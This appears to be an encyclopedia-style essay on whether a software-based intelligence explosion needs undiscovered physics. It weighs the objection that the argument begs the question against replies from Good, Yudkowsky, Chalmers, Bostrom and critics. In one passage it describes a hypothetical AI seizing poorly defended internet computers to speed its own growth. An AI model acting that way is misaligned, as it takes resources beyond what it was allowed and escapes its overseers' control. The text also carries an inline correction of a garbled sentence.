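# Does a software-based intelligence explosion require undiscovered physics? The question-begging objection and the replies

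## What a software-based intelligence explosion is, and what the objection says

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast and accelerating progress in artificial intelligence (AI), during which AI systems design better AI systems. In the software-based version, the gains come from better programs alone, while the stock of computer chips stays roughly constant. Mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether an explosion could happen and how fast it would go.

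Some critics object that the argument for an intelligence explosion is circular. They say an explosion needs a next step in physics or computing that nobody has found, and that believers assume both that the step exists and that a machine would reach it first. They add that anyone allowed to assume this could just as well assume faster-than-light travel.

### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better machines, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would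 be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Three years earlier, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) had sketched a route to such a machine. Engineers would first build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money, they could probably match a human baby, and for a few per cent more, a baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than it ever had. Good guessed 1978 as the date. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought this unlikely. The volume's editor was more doubtful, and added a note that some problems, such as those of psychical research, might remain unsolved for a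 very long time even with a very good artificial intelligence.

The intelligence explosion Good described was not limited to software. He considered the possibility that a machine might refuse to design its successor for fear of losing its job, as one did in a science fiction story, and answered that it could still improve itself "by acquiring new equipment". He declined to describe the later stages: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Those are principles of machine design, though a critic who suspects that the argument hides an unknown next step can point to Good's question. Good's account of the crucial stage is quite mundane. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, he thought it fairly probable that they could reach ultraintelligence by spending twice as much.

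### Three sources of AI progress

Good's machine improves through better programs, better equipment and more equipment, all at once. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, separates these means into three sources of progress. In each, AI systems could take over work that people now do, and the better AI that results could then do that work better still. The sources differ mostly in how long a round of improvement takes.

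| Source of progress | What AI systems would take over | Main delay in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | Research and engineering at AI companies | Training a new leading model: about three months |
| Better chips | Research and design at chip companies and their suppliers | Fitting new technology into factories and printing new chips: many months |
| More chips | Building and running chip factories, with the help of robots | Building a factory: years |

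"Software" here covers nearly everything except the chips. It includes the neural network's structure, the training method, the choice of data, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, and the programs that let a model use tools such as a web browser. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses two examples to distinguish software progress from hardware progress. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was mostly a larger version of GPT-2, and its new abilities came mainly from more computing power. In image recognition, by contrast, better methods reduced the computing power needed to train a leading system to a fixed standard by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019.

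A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress that comes from software improvements made by AI, while the amount of hardware stays roughly constant. Forethought says it would start when AI systems can do all of AI research, from choosing a question and designing the experiment to building and testing the new system. Companies could soon afterwards run far more of these automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. The automated researchers would find better software, which would make them more capable or cheaper to run, so the next round of research would have more and better researchers.

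Forethought holds the hardware fixed to find out whether software could sustain an explosion by itself, although nobody expects companies to stop buying chips. It also describes an explosion that draws on better software and better chips together, and a broader one in which robots also build the factories. An objection that rules out the software-based explosion would not rule out these slower ones unless it applied to them too.

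### Fast takeoff and begging the question

A fast takeoff is a passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI in months or less, though writers use different time spans. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes, hours or days, and "moderate" if it took months or years. Forethought considers dramatic gains "within months". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, preferred the term "hard takeoff". Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, refused to put numbers on its course because he thought real progress would contain too many jumps and bottlenecks for any equation to capture.

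How long the explosion takes matters in practice. When users find a way around a model's safety training today, its developer can patch the weakness in the next version. A textbook chapter from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, points out that this approach could still work in a slow takeoff, but a fast one might leave no time for it.

The term "fast takeoff" describes how quickly AI improves, whereas "software intelligence explosion" describes what drives the improvement, so either could occur without the other. Yudkowsky imagines an AI improving itself so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years, until it seizes the poorly defended computers on the internet and speeds up enormously. That would be a fast takeoff, but much of the acceleration would come from extra hardware. Conversely, software could improve itself at an accelerating pace and still take many years to far exceed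 human ability. Thorstad calculates that if machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. That is extremely fast by the standards of most technologies, but much too slow for a fast takeoff.

An argument begs the question when it rests on a premise that only someone who already accepts the conclusion would accept. Suppose a customer asks whether a used-car dealer is honest, and the dealer's brother replies, "He must be, he told me so himself." This gives the customer no new reason to trust the dealer, because only someone who already trusts him has reason to take his word.

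In ordinary English, "begging the question" often has the looser meaning of raising a question. Yudkowsky at first used it this way in this debate, writing that a sudden leap in intelligence would "beg the question" of what changes had produced it, but he changed the verb to "demand" after a reader objected. The distinction matters because an argument that begs the question gives a doubter no reason to accept its conclusion, whereas one that raises an unanswered question may only be incomplete, and someone may complete it. A premise may also be doubtful or short of evidence without making the argument circular.

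### The objection in numbered premises

The faster-than-light objection is an informal one, without a known author or a standard text. The wording here is a reconstruction:

1. Explosive growth in AI needs a next step beyond present physics or present computing.
2. Nobody knows that such a step exists.
3. People who predict an intelligence explosion assume that the step exists and that an AI will find it first.
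4. With equal right, one could assume that faster-than-light travel is possible and that an AI will find out how to achieve it.

Therefore the prediction begs the question, and it deserves no more belief than a prediction of faster-than-light travel.

The phrase "physics or present computing" combines two different things. Undiscovered physics means laws or effects outside present theory. A program that nobody has written yet for an existing chip is undiscovered in a much weaker sense, since present theory may already allow it. The comparison with faster-than-light travel seems more natural to a reader who is thinking of new laws of nature than to one who is thinking of a more efficient way to train a neural network.

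Published critics have made parts of the same complaint, mostly without the part about physics. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a scenario in which one part of an AI system improves rapidly but adds nothing to the system's overall performance until it crosses a threshold, after which that performance shoots up. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an online essay, objects that this reasoning assumes its conclusion, because nothing in the scenario explains why the crucial part should improve within days or hours.

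(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an online essay, objects that this argument "assumes what it is trying to prove", because Bostrom gives no reason why the crucial part should improve within days or hours.)

That objection is about speed. A forum post, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, comes closer to the premise about unknown steps. It argues that believers treat intelligence as a "cornucopia" of novelty. The post instead compares intelligence to a searchlight. A brighter light helps only if it reaches the next discovery, and the distances between discoveries may grow faster than the light's reach.

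Thorstad makes the most careful of these objections, and does not claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Thorstad argues that it would require growth so fast and sustained that its defenders need extraordinary evidence for it. Even if they showed that such growth requires no undiscovered physics, they would still need to provide that evidence.

### The proponents' short reply

Proponents say an explosion needs better programs on existing machines, not a step beyond present physics or computing. Forethought states that its analysis depends only on ordinary software improvements feeding back into themselves, and doesn't require a discontinuous jump in ability. Its examples of such improvements include training a model on people's ratings of its answers and prompting it to reason step by step, neither of which required new physics.

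Yudkowsky accepts that finite hardware has limits under anything like the present laws of physics. On this view, the prediction of a hard takeoff still holds if those limits lie far above the human brain. Yudkowsky also suspects that hardware is well ahead of the theory of how to use it, since a 2008 processor ran at about two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, as one commenter replied, the brain makes up for slow neurons by running billions of them in parallel. Good had already considered both facts in 1965 and concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be massively parallel too.

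The reply still leaves something unknown, because the better programs do not exist yet. A critic can drop the claim about physics and say instead that proponents assume a long supply of undiscovered algorithms. This weaker objection is harder to dismiss, and it applies more to Yudkowsky than to Forethought. Forethought extrapolates from a record of many small improvements, while Yudkowsky expects a discontinuity once an AI can do AI theory as human researchers do, so his view depends more on insights that nobody can yet describe.

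The answer depends on seven checks. The comparison with faster-than-light travel holds only if current theory rules out better software in the same way. The charge of circularity holds only if nobody could accept the premises without already believing in the explosion. Physical limits matter because a computer close to them could not support a much greater intelligence, whatever programs it ran. Computability matters because intelligence might involve something that no ordinary program can carry out. Headroom, or how much software can still improve while running on existing chips, determines how far an explosion could go. Feedback determines whether each round of improvement takes less time than the one before, which Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* models with differential equations. The last check concerns the later inventions that people expect from a superhuman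 AI, some of which may need new physics even if the explosion does not.

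## Testing the comparison with faster-than-light travel

The objection's fourth premise is that anyone who is justified in assuming a supply of better AI software is equally justified in assuming faster-than-light travel. This holds only if the two have the same standing in known physics. Any assumed advance falls into one of four classes.

| Class | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Already demonstrated | Somebody has built it, or it occurs in nature | Heavier-than-air flight |
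| Allowed by known physics but unbuilt | Established theory permits it, using only ingredients known to exist | An antimatter bomb |
| Not known to be allowed | Theory leaves the matter open, or permits it only with ingredients nobody has found | A warp drive |
| Forbidden by known physics | It contradicts a well-tested law | A perpetual motion machine |

"Forbidden" here means forbidden by present theory, which may be wrong. A question-and-answer page, *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible*, points out that Newton's theory of gravity also had extensive support until physicists found cases where it failed. The page suggests that a superintelligent AI that found a similar error in today's physics might do things people now think impossible, such as travelling faster than light. That speculation does need undiscovered physics, so the objection to it is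 fair. But the speculation is about what an AI might do after becoming superintelligent, not about the intelligence explosion that would get it there.

### Why physics stands in the way of faster-than-light travel

Special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space, time and motion, bars any object with mass from accelerating past the speed of light. An object of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has a kinetic energy of

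(γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

and *c* is the speed of light. As *v* approaches *c*, γ grows without limit. Accelerating a spacecraft to 90% of light speed takes at least 1.3 times *mc*², the energy equivalent of its whole mass. Reaching 99% takes about 6 times *mc*², and 99.99% about 70 times. Light speed itself would take infinite energy, so a cleverer engine design would not help.

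A traveller could still cover enormous distances in a lifetime, because time passes more slowly aboard a fast ship. Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron (2026), in *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes*, recount a calculation by the physicist Edwin McMillan in which a steadily accelerating ship crosses 1.2 billion light-years in 21 years of ship time, while more than a billion years pass on Earth. The ship never overtakes a ray of light, and even this journey would need an unattainable amount of energy.

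General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is less restrictive because it allows space itself to stretch and shrink. In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre described a "warp drive", a bubble that contracts the space in front of it and expands the space behind. A ship inside could move faster than light relative to distant observers without outrunning the light beside it. Einstein's equations allow this geometry, but they also determine what matter and energy it would require.

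Alcubierre's bubble needs negative energy. It breaks what physicists call the weak energy condition:

*T*<sub>μν</sub>*t*<sup>μ</sup>*t*<sup>ν</sup> ≥ 0

Here *T* describes the matter and energy at a point, and *t* is the path through spacetime of an observer passing that point. The condition means that no observer measures a negative energy density, however they are moving. According to Celmaster and Rubin (2025), in *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives*, physicists generally believe that all matter obeys it when quantum effects play no part. Quantum fields can break the condition, but nobody has described a warp drive that works by using them.

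Several physicists have tried to design a warp drive without negative energy. In 2020 Erik Lentz proposed one that seemed to need only an ordinary plasma. Santiago, Schuster and Visser (2021) then proved in *Generic warp drives violate the null energy condition* that every physically reasonable warp drive in the framework used by Lentz and others must violate the weak energy condition. The two published results conflicted until Celmaster and Rubin recalculated Lentz's design and found regions of negative energy that he had missed, partly because of a sign error.

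These proofs rest on assumptions. *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes* (2026) notes that one general proof by the physicist Ken Olum depends on a particular definition of faster-than-light travel, and that the theorem of Santiago and colleagues does not cover a proposal using thin membranes of unlimited extent. Faster-than-light travel also faces difficulties besides negative energy. Barzegar and colleagues cite work showing that a crew could not create or control a faster-than-light bubble on demand, and that radiation building up at its edge would probably destroy it.

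Known physics rules out accelerating past light speed. No one has shown that physics allows warp drives, and most of the evidence is against them.

### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, is an existence proof of general intelligence. It shows that general intelligence is physically possible, even if nobody understands how the brain works. The comparison with faster-than-light travel fails on this point because nobody has ever observed anything travelling faster than light.

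The brain shows that matter can think, but not that a computer program can, since a brain might do something that ordinary computation cannot. If it doesn't, known physics allows human-level machine thought. AI systems have already demonstrated much of it. But in *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) explains that no AI at the time could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, though groups of people do this on their own.

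Byrnes also treats the brain as evidence that better learning algorithms exist. The instructions for building a brain must fit in the human genome, which is rather small, so the brain's method of learning can't be hugely complicated. Yet the same brain design, unmodified, was enough to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, does this. If Byrnes is right, brains already use at least one powerful learning algorithm that nobody has discovered. Physics therefore allows such an algorithm, but that doesn't show how well it would run on today's chips.

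Copying a mind and running it faster would require even less innovation. A program that did a human researcher's work would be as easy to copy as any other. But copies have to share hardware, so with a fixed stock of chips, a company could run more of them, or run them faster, only by making the program more efficient or taking chips away from other work.

An objector can accept all this and reply that the brain proves only that human-level thought is possible, whereas an intelligence explosion is supposed to go far beyond it. In the discussion under *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, the blogger Alexander Kruel (2012) argues that the existence of chimpanzees and humans does not prove that anything could surpass humans as humans surpass chimpanzees. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* suggests that the laws of physics may prevent the human brain from evolving into a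 much more powerful one. Bigger brains have slower connections, and a signal takes over 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

The rejoinder is logically correct. But the limits Scientific American describes concern living neurons and need not apply to chips. A commenter on *contra yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* asks what would allow humans to pull so far ahead of other animals yet stop AI from pulling ahead of humans. The question shifts some of the burden of proof back to the objector, though it isn't evidence that such an AI is possible.

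The existence of birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but not that supersonic flight was. Aircraft later achieved both. Kruel replies in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* that artificial flight has never matched birds and insects for energy efficiency or manoeuvrability. Commenters answer that the comparison is unfair because small things are relatively stronger than large ones, whatever their design. Engineers can therefore surpass a natural example in some respects, but its existence doesn't guarantee that they can surpass it in every respect.

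Even if the rejoinder is right, the existence proof still supports the possibility of a machine as able as the best human researchers, because the brain it relies on need not be an average one. Many fast copies of such a machine could do AI research around the clock, which is all that Forethought's account requires at the start. The physicist David Deutsch doubts that even this would matter much, because "we already have billions of humans". *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, which collects objections of this kind, answers that speed, easy copying and shared goals would transform the world by themselves. Deutsch's doubt about the importance of such machines gives no reason to think them impossible.

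Whether known physics allows intelligence vastly above human depends on what the phrase means. If it means a large number of first-rate researchers thinking very fast, known physics allows it, within limits set by energy and hardware. One commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* says the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. If it means thoughts that no number of people could ever have, nobody has described it precisely enough to check, so strictly it is "not known to be allowed".

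Warp drives are in that class, so the objector's comparison comes closest to working here. But theorems show that broad families of warp drives need a form of energy that ordinary matter never has, while no comparable theorem rules out arranging ordinary matter into a better thinker than a human.

### Discoveries without signposts

A stronger version of the objection does not depend on physics. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel imagines uploading a Babylonian mathematician to a supercomputer, so that his mind runs far faster. Kruel argues that anyone who expects the mathematician to discover modern science is assuming that he could find conceptual revolutions by brute force. Even if he also received a detailed explanation of how his own mind worked, he would still have to pick better algorithms out of a vast space of possible ones to become more intelligent. Kruel writes that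 "unknown unknowns are not signposted", where unknown unknowns are things that people do not even know they are missing.

Kruel supports this by arguing that researchers often can't tell which work will matter. When Benoît Mandelbrot studied fractals, shapes that repeat their pattern at smaller and smaller scales, nobody foresaw that film-makers would use them to generate landscapes. Kruel thinks important discoveries happen because many people with different aims explore many unpromising routes at once, with constant feedback from experiments, and that a single machine with a single simple goal would neglect most of those routes. Kruel also asks whether a chimpanzee's brain would quickly reach human level if it ran a million times faster and, if not, why a faster human-level mind should get beyond the human level.

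Gwern, a commenter on the essay, answers that chimpanzees are a poor comparison because, unlike humans, they have never improved their own abilities or built computers. Gwern also disputes that a simple program cannot produce anything new. Simple chess and Go programs find fascinating moves, and a program that imitated evolution once designed a circuit that stopped working without certain parts, even though those parts were not connected to the rest. This poses a problem for Kruel, who describes evolution as great at finding needles in haystacks, because a computer can run an evolutionary search too. Kruel replies that the ability to speed evolution up considerably is one more assumption about what is technically feasible.

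Kruel's *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* asks, among other questions, why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone. A later commenter could reply that one had since done so. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned this way in 2017 by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human player.

Others in that discussion question how much of discovery is luck. One commenter observes that innovation increases where there are more scientists with more time and better connections to one another, and that much of it is engineering based on known laws. Even if discovery were a matter of luck, more attempts would produce more discoveries. Another commenter replies that some universities now have more scientists than there were at any time in the nineteenth century, yet ideas as big as evolution or Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism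 do not keep appearing. This raises a serious doubt about how quickly research effort produces results, but it doesn't show that the effort stops producing them.

Kruel concedes that speeding up the whole Babylonian world would bring some insights sooner, and asks how much sooner. At a millionfold speed-up, four thousand years of thinking would take about a day and a half. But crops would still grow at their old pace, and planets would still take as long to return to the same place in the sky. The uploaded Babylonian might therefore make great progress in mathematics but very little in chemistry.

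An AI working on AI software is in a better position than the Babylonian. It can start from most of what people have written, including earlier AI research. It can also test a new training method by measuring whether the method reaches the same performance with less compute. The AI still has to come up with the ideas, but it can find out fairly soon whether one has worked. Mandelbrot had no such test for whether fractals would become useful.

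A result in mathematics now provides evidence that an AI system can find a needle in a haystack without inspecting every straw. *Brute intelligence* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Fable model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when one can reverse a set of polynomial formulas. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, judged the example "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The conjecture was a known unknown, though, because mathematicians had already posed the question and knew how to check an answer.

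Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives a modern version of the remaining worry, which is that current AI is very good at prediction within an existing framework, but replacing the framework takes a different skill. A system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted the results perfectly and still "would never have found radio". If that's right, AI might speed up software research that people already know how to do, then stall when progress needs a new kind of question. That would limit how far an intelligence explosion could go, and this worry is a much better argument than the comparison with faster-than-light travel.

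### An unknown algorithm is not unknown physics

The comparison misleads partly because it treats an unwritten program like an unknown law of nature. Byrnes mentions wheels on suitcases, which people could have had many years earlier without any new physics. He concedes that such late discoveries are rare for technologies with extreme profit potential, which is some reason to doubt that a hugely better algorithm is waiting to be found.

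Byrnes's other example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. A million-dollar prize had not yet produced a proof, but Byrnes pointed out that this did not show the proof had to be extraordinarily complicated. Finding a proof may take new mathematical ideas, but it doesn't require new physics.

A commenter on *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* draws a similar distinction with buildings. A detailed plan for a new kind of skyscraper in steel and concrete would probably work. A detailed plan for a space elevator made of candy canes would probably fail, because candy canes are a poor construction material. Better AI software is like the skyscraper in that it would use materials known to work. But nobody has a detailed plan for it yet, and a critic may reasonably ask how long it will take to draw one up.

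### Possible does not mean soon

Proponents can misuse the distinction too, by concluding that something will happen soon because physics allows it. Kruel's example is an antimatter bomb, which no law of nature forbids but nobody needs to prepare for. Physicists can already make antimatter, and half a gram would be enough for an explosion the size of Hiroshima's, but producing that much would take two billion years by the estimate Kruel cites.

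Kruel separates five claims: that fast self-improvement is logically possible, that it is physically possible, that it is economically feasible, that it is the default outcome, and that human-level AI will arrive quickly. Kruel treats the probability of an intelligence explosion as the probability that all five are true. Gwern objects that the claims overlap, since anything physically possible is also logically possible, and that counting them separately makes the joint probability too low. For example, two independent claims with a probability of 0.99 each have a joint probability of about 0.98. Splitting each claim into three parts and capping each part at 0.99 lowers the joint probability to 0.94, although nobody has learned anything new. Kruel accepted the criticism.

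The correct method multiplies each probability on the assumption that the earlier claims are true. For two claims it gives

P(allowed and soon) = P(allowed) × P(soon, given that it is allowed)

The brain is good evidence that the first factor is high for human-level machine thought. It provides almost no evidence about the second, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to the human brain. Any estimate of how soon machines could reach that level has to come from the record of AI research.

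## Testing whether the argument assumes its own conclusion

According to the faster-than-light objection, the prediction of an intelligence explosion begs the question. A reader can check this without knowing any physics by listing the premises behind the prediction and asking what reason a doubter would have to accept each one.

Suppose a company predicts that its new drug will cure a disease. If its only reason is that the drug is an effective treatment, the argument is circular, because the reason restates the prediction. If its reason is that the drug killed diseased cells in a dish, the argument is merely under-supported. A doubter can accept the laboratory result, and a trial in patients could supply the missing evidence. The company might instead claim only that the drug will cure people if it works in them as it did in the dish. Someone who thinks the drug will fail can still accept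 this conditional claim.

An argument isn't circular just because its conclusion follows once someone grants all the premises, since that is true of every valid argument.

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers have each published an argument detailed enough to test in this way. Each argument depends on a premise about how strongly one improvement in intelligence leads to the next, and none has a premise about undiscovered physics.

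### Yudkowsky's feedback argument

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on hard takeoff compares spending interest with reinvesting it. Someone who owns a bond and spends the interest collects a total of *y* = *mt* after *t* years, where *m* is the yearly payment. Someone who uses the interest to buy more bonds has a holding *y* that grows according to

d*y*/d*t* = *my*

where *m* is now the rate of return. The more there is, the faster it grows, which is compound interest.

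People use their discoveries to do further research, but they have not been able to use them to redesign their own brains. An AI could use its discoveries to rewrite its own algorithms. Yudkowsky calls this folding the graph in on itself, because the output of the improving process now improves the process. Human technology has grown roughly exponentially without this loop, so he thinks it would be odd if growth followed the same curve with the loop added.

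Yudkowsky next argues that a moderate pace is unlikely. In his view, a process that improves itself should either peter out, as improvements stop producing further improvements, or explode. Only an "exactly right law of diminishing returns" would keep it in between. He cites human evolution as evidence against petering out. Our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in five million years, and each further step in intelligence apparently did not require exponentially more brain.

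The argument is not circular, because a doubter can accept that an AI would have this extra loop, and can examine the evidence from evolution, without believing in an explosion. Its weak point is the claim that a middle outcome is unlikely. One commenter objected that the growth rate *m* can take any value and that no line separates fast from slow. *y* doubles every 35 years if *m* is 0.02 a year, every year if *m* is 0.7, and every month if *m* is 8.3. The equation is the same in all three cases, so only measuring *m* can show which case applies.

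Yudkowsky did not mean the equation literally. A more general version supports part of the claim:

d*y*/d*t* = *my*<sup>*p*</sup>

Steady exponential growth requires *p* to be exactly 1. If *p* is even slightly larger, the percentage growth rate keeps rising and, mathematically, *y* becomes infinite in a finite time. If *p* is slightly smaller than 1, growth continues at a slowly falling percentage rate and could remain moderate for decades. Considering only whether growth peters out or explodes omits this case.

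Yudkowsky replied to another commenter that speeds people would consider moderate are a small part of all possible speeds, just as temperatures people can live in are rare in the universe. The size of that part depends on how one assigns probabilities. If doubling times can range from one second to a billion years, and every tenfold range is equally likely, the chance of a doubling time between a month and a century is almost one in five. The commenter answered that AI development starts at a human pace, because people do the early work and build the machines. This makes a moderate speed more likely than it would be in a random draw.

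Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the size of the feedback as an open problem and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which went critical in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If all of them had emerged immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Knowing that feedback is strong enough to sustain growth is therefore not enough to determine how fast the growth is, which also depends on the delay in each round.

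By analogy, AI research with *k* below 1 would die out. With *k* slightly above 1, it would resemble ordinary economic growth but be somewhat faster. An explosion would need *k* well above 1 and short delays. Yudkowsky defends this last possibility but concedes that nobody understands the range of possible thinking algorithms well enough to calculate *k* as Enrico Fermi did for the reactor. The 2008 prediction is therefore under-supported, though the conditional claim that an explosion follows if the returns are large and quick enough is sound.

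### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010) states the premises most clearly in *The Singularity*. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
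3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is something that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to try. Chalmers is careful not to count everything that would prevent superintelligence as a defeater, since the conclusion would then be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

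The first two premises have independent support. Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, and engineers may one day be able to simulate a brain. Once a method such as machine learning has produced AI, people can probably improve the method. The third premise depends on the claim that a designer's skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion to its intelligence, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

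If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers responds in *The Singularity* (2012), a reply to 26 commentaries that has the same main title as his earlier paper. He says the argument excludes such a series by definition, because each generation must beat the last by at least a fixed amount. This answers only the logical objection. Chalmers agrees that one can still question whether machines could keep making gains of that size, which is a factual matter.

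The main evidence in the 2010 paper is a comparison between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person. Chalmers suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability led to a huge difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation, from a time when the easy discoveries in computing were still available. The comparison is also better evidence about design ability than about intelligence, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. It is also unclear whether Turing's machines could design anything themselves, as the thesis requires.

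A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody of Good's argument. A "superteacher", better at teaching than any existing teacher, would also be better at teaching teachers, so there would "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'". Hardly anyone would believe this, though the argument has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suggests that the parody may fail because human brains have limited capacity, so better teaching eventually brings diminishing returns. AI may differ in an important way, because its designers can change the machine itself. But the parody shows that Good's argument needs evidence for proportionality, since its form alone doesn't establish its conclusion.

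Chalmers admits he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible, and is mildly disappointed that no commentator focused on the proportionality thesis. The thesis concerns the relation between a designer and its product, and researchers could test it on successive generations of machines, so it doesn't just restate the conclusion. The thesis needs more support, but the argument's conditional form is valid. If the thesis holds for enough generations and nothing interferes, superintelligence follows.

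That conclusion is also weaker than the claim that software would cause a fast takeoff. Chalmers takes "soon after" to mean within decades, and he supports his expectation of faster steps by assuming that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the speed of improvement as a ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

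Optimization power is the amount of effort going into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. The equation is close to a definition, so a sceptic can accept it. The disagreement is about how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

Benthall (2017) works out two cases in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. If a system contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is roughly linear. Bostrom's own model uses a third assumption.

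| As intelligence *I* rises, recalcitrance | Growth in intelligence |
|---|---|
| falls as 1/*I* | Hyperbolic, becoming infinite in a finite time |
| stays constant | Exponential |
| rises in proportion to *I* | Roughly linear |

Bostrom bases the first assumption on history. In a passage Thorstad quotes, Bostrom supposes that roughly constant human effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and advances in software. If the same effort keeps producing larger absolute gains, each unit of gain must be requiring less effort.

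Bostrom then adds the system's own effort. Let people contribute one unit of effort and the system *I* units, starting at *I* = 1. The equation becomes

d*I*/d*t* = *k*(1 + *I*)*I*

where *k* is the value that gives an 18-month doubling when people work alone. Intelligence now doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 and becomes infinite at 18. Infinity here only marks the point where the model must fail.

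The historical premise is not circular, since anyone can check it, but Thorstad argues that it is wrong. He cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Effort was therefore far from constant, and recalcitrance may not have fallen at all. Thorstad also denies that doubling a chip's capacity doubles the intelligence of the machine that uses it. The research figures concern chips, so they don't show how recalcitrance has changed in software, but they remove most of the support Bostrom offered.

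### Which of Bostrom's scenarios restate the conclusion

Thorstad finds five reasons in *Superintelligence* for expecting low recalcitrance, and considers three of them plausible but too weak. After simulating one human brain, engineers might quickly simplify the simulation or copy other people's brains. An AI that had learned from little data might improve by reading a great library. And anyone could run an AI on more hardware. Each could bring a quick gain, but Thorstad sees no reason to think the gains would continue for long enough. The library example is particularly weak now, because developers already train language models on much of the public internet.

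Thorstad says the other two reasons restate "the core hope" behind the idea. One is that a single clever software insight might produce superintelligence. The other is that an AI's general reasoning might become the main factor in its performance, and the AI might then use that reasoning to improve itself. Thorstad accepts that both are possible but finds no evidence in the book that either is likely.

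The second of these resembles the two-subsystems scenario, in which a fast-improving part adds nothing until it crosses a threshold. An example shows where *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* is right to call that scenario circular. Suppose an AI has two parts, and its performance equals the score of the better one. The first part scores 50 and gains one point a year, while the second scores 1 and doubles every year. For almost six years, outside observers see growth of about 2% a year. Then the second part overtakes the first, and performance starts to double every year.

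The scenario therefore explains how slow progress could suddenly become much faster if its premises hold, and it does so without assuming its conclusion. As an argument for a takeoff lasting days, however, it is circular. Such a takeoff would require the hidden part to improve within days, and someone who doubts that AI can improve that quickly will doubt that the part can too.

The one-key-insight scenario supposes that programmers lack only one idea needed for human-level AI. When they find it, the AI might leap from below human level to far above it. This is hard to dispute as a conditional, but it is close to circular as evidence, because it assumes that only one idea separates people from a vastly superhuman machine, which is most of what a sceptic denies. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls the supposition "grossly implausible", given how complex human intelligence is and how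 steadily AI research has progressed.

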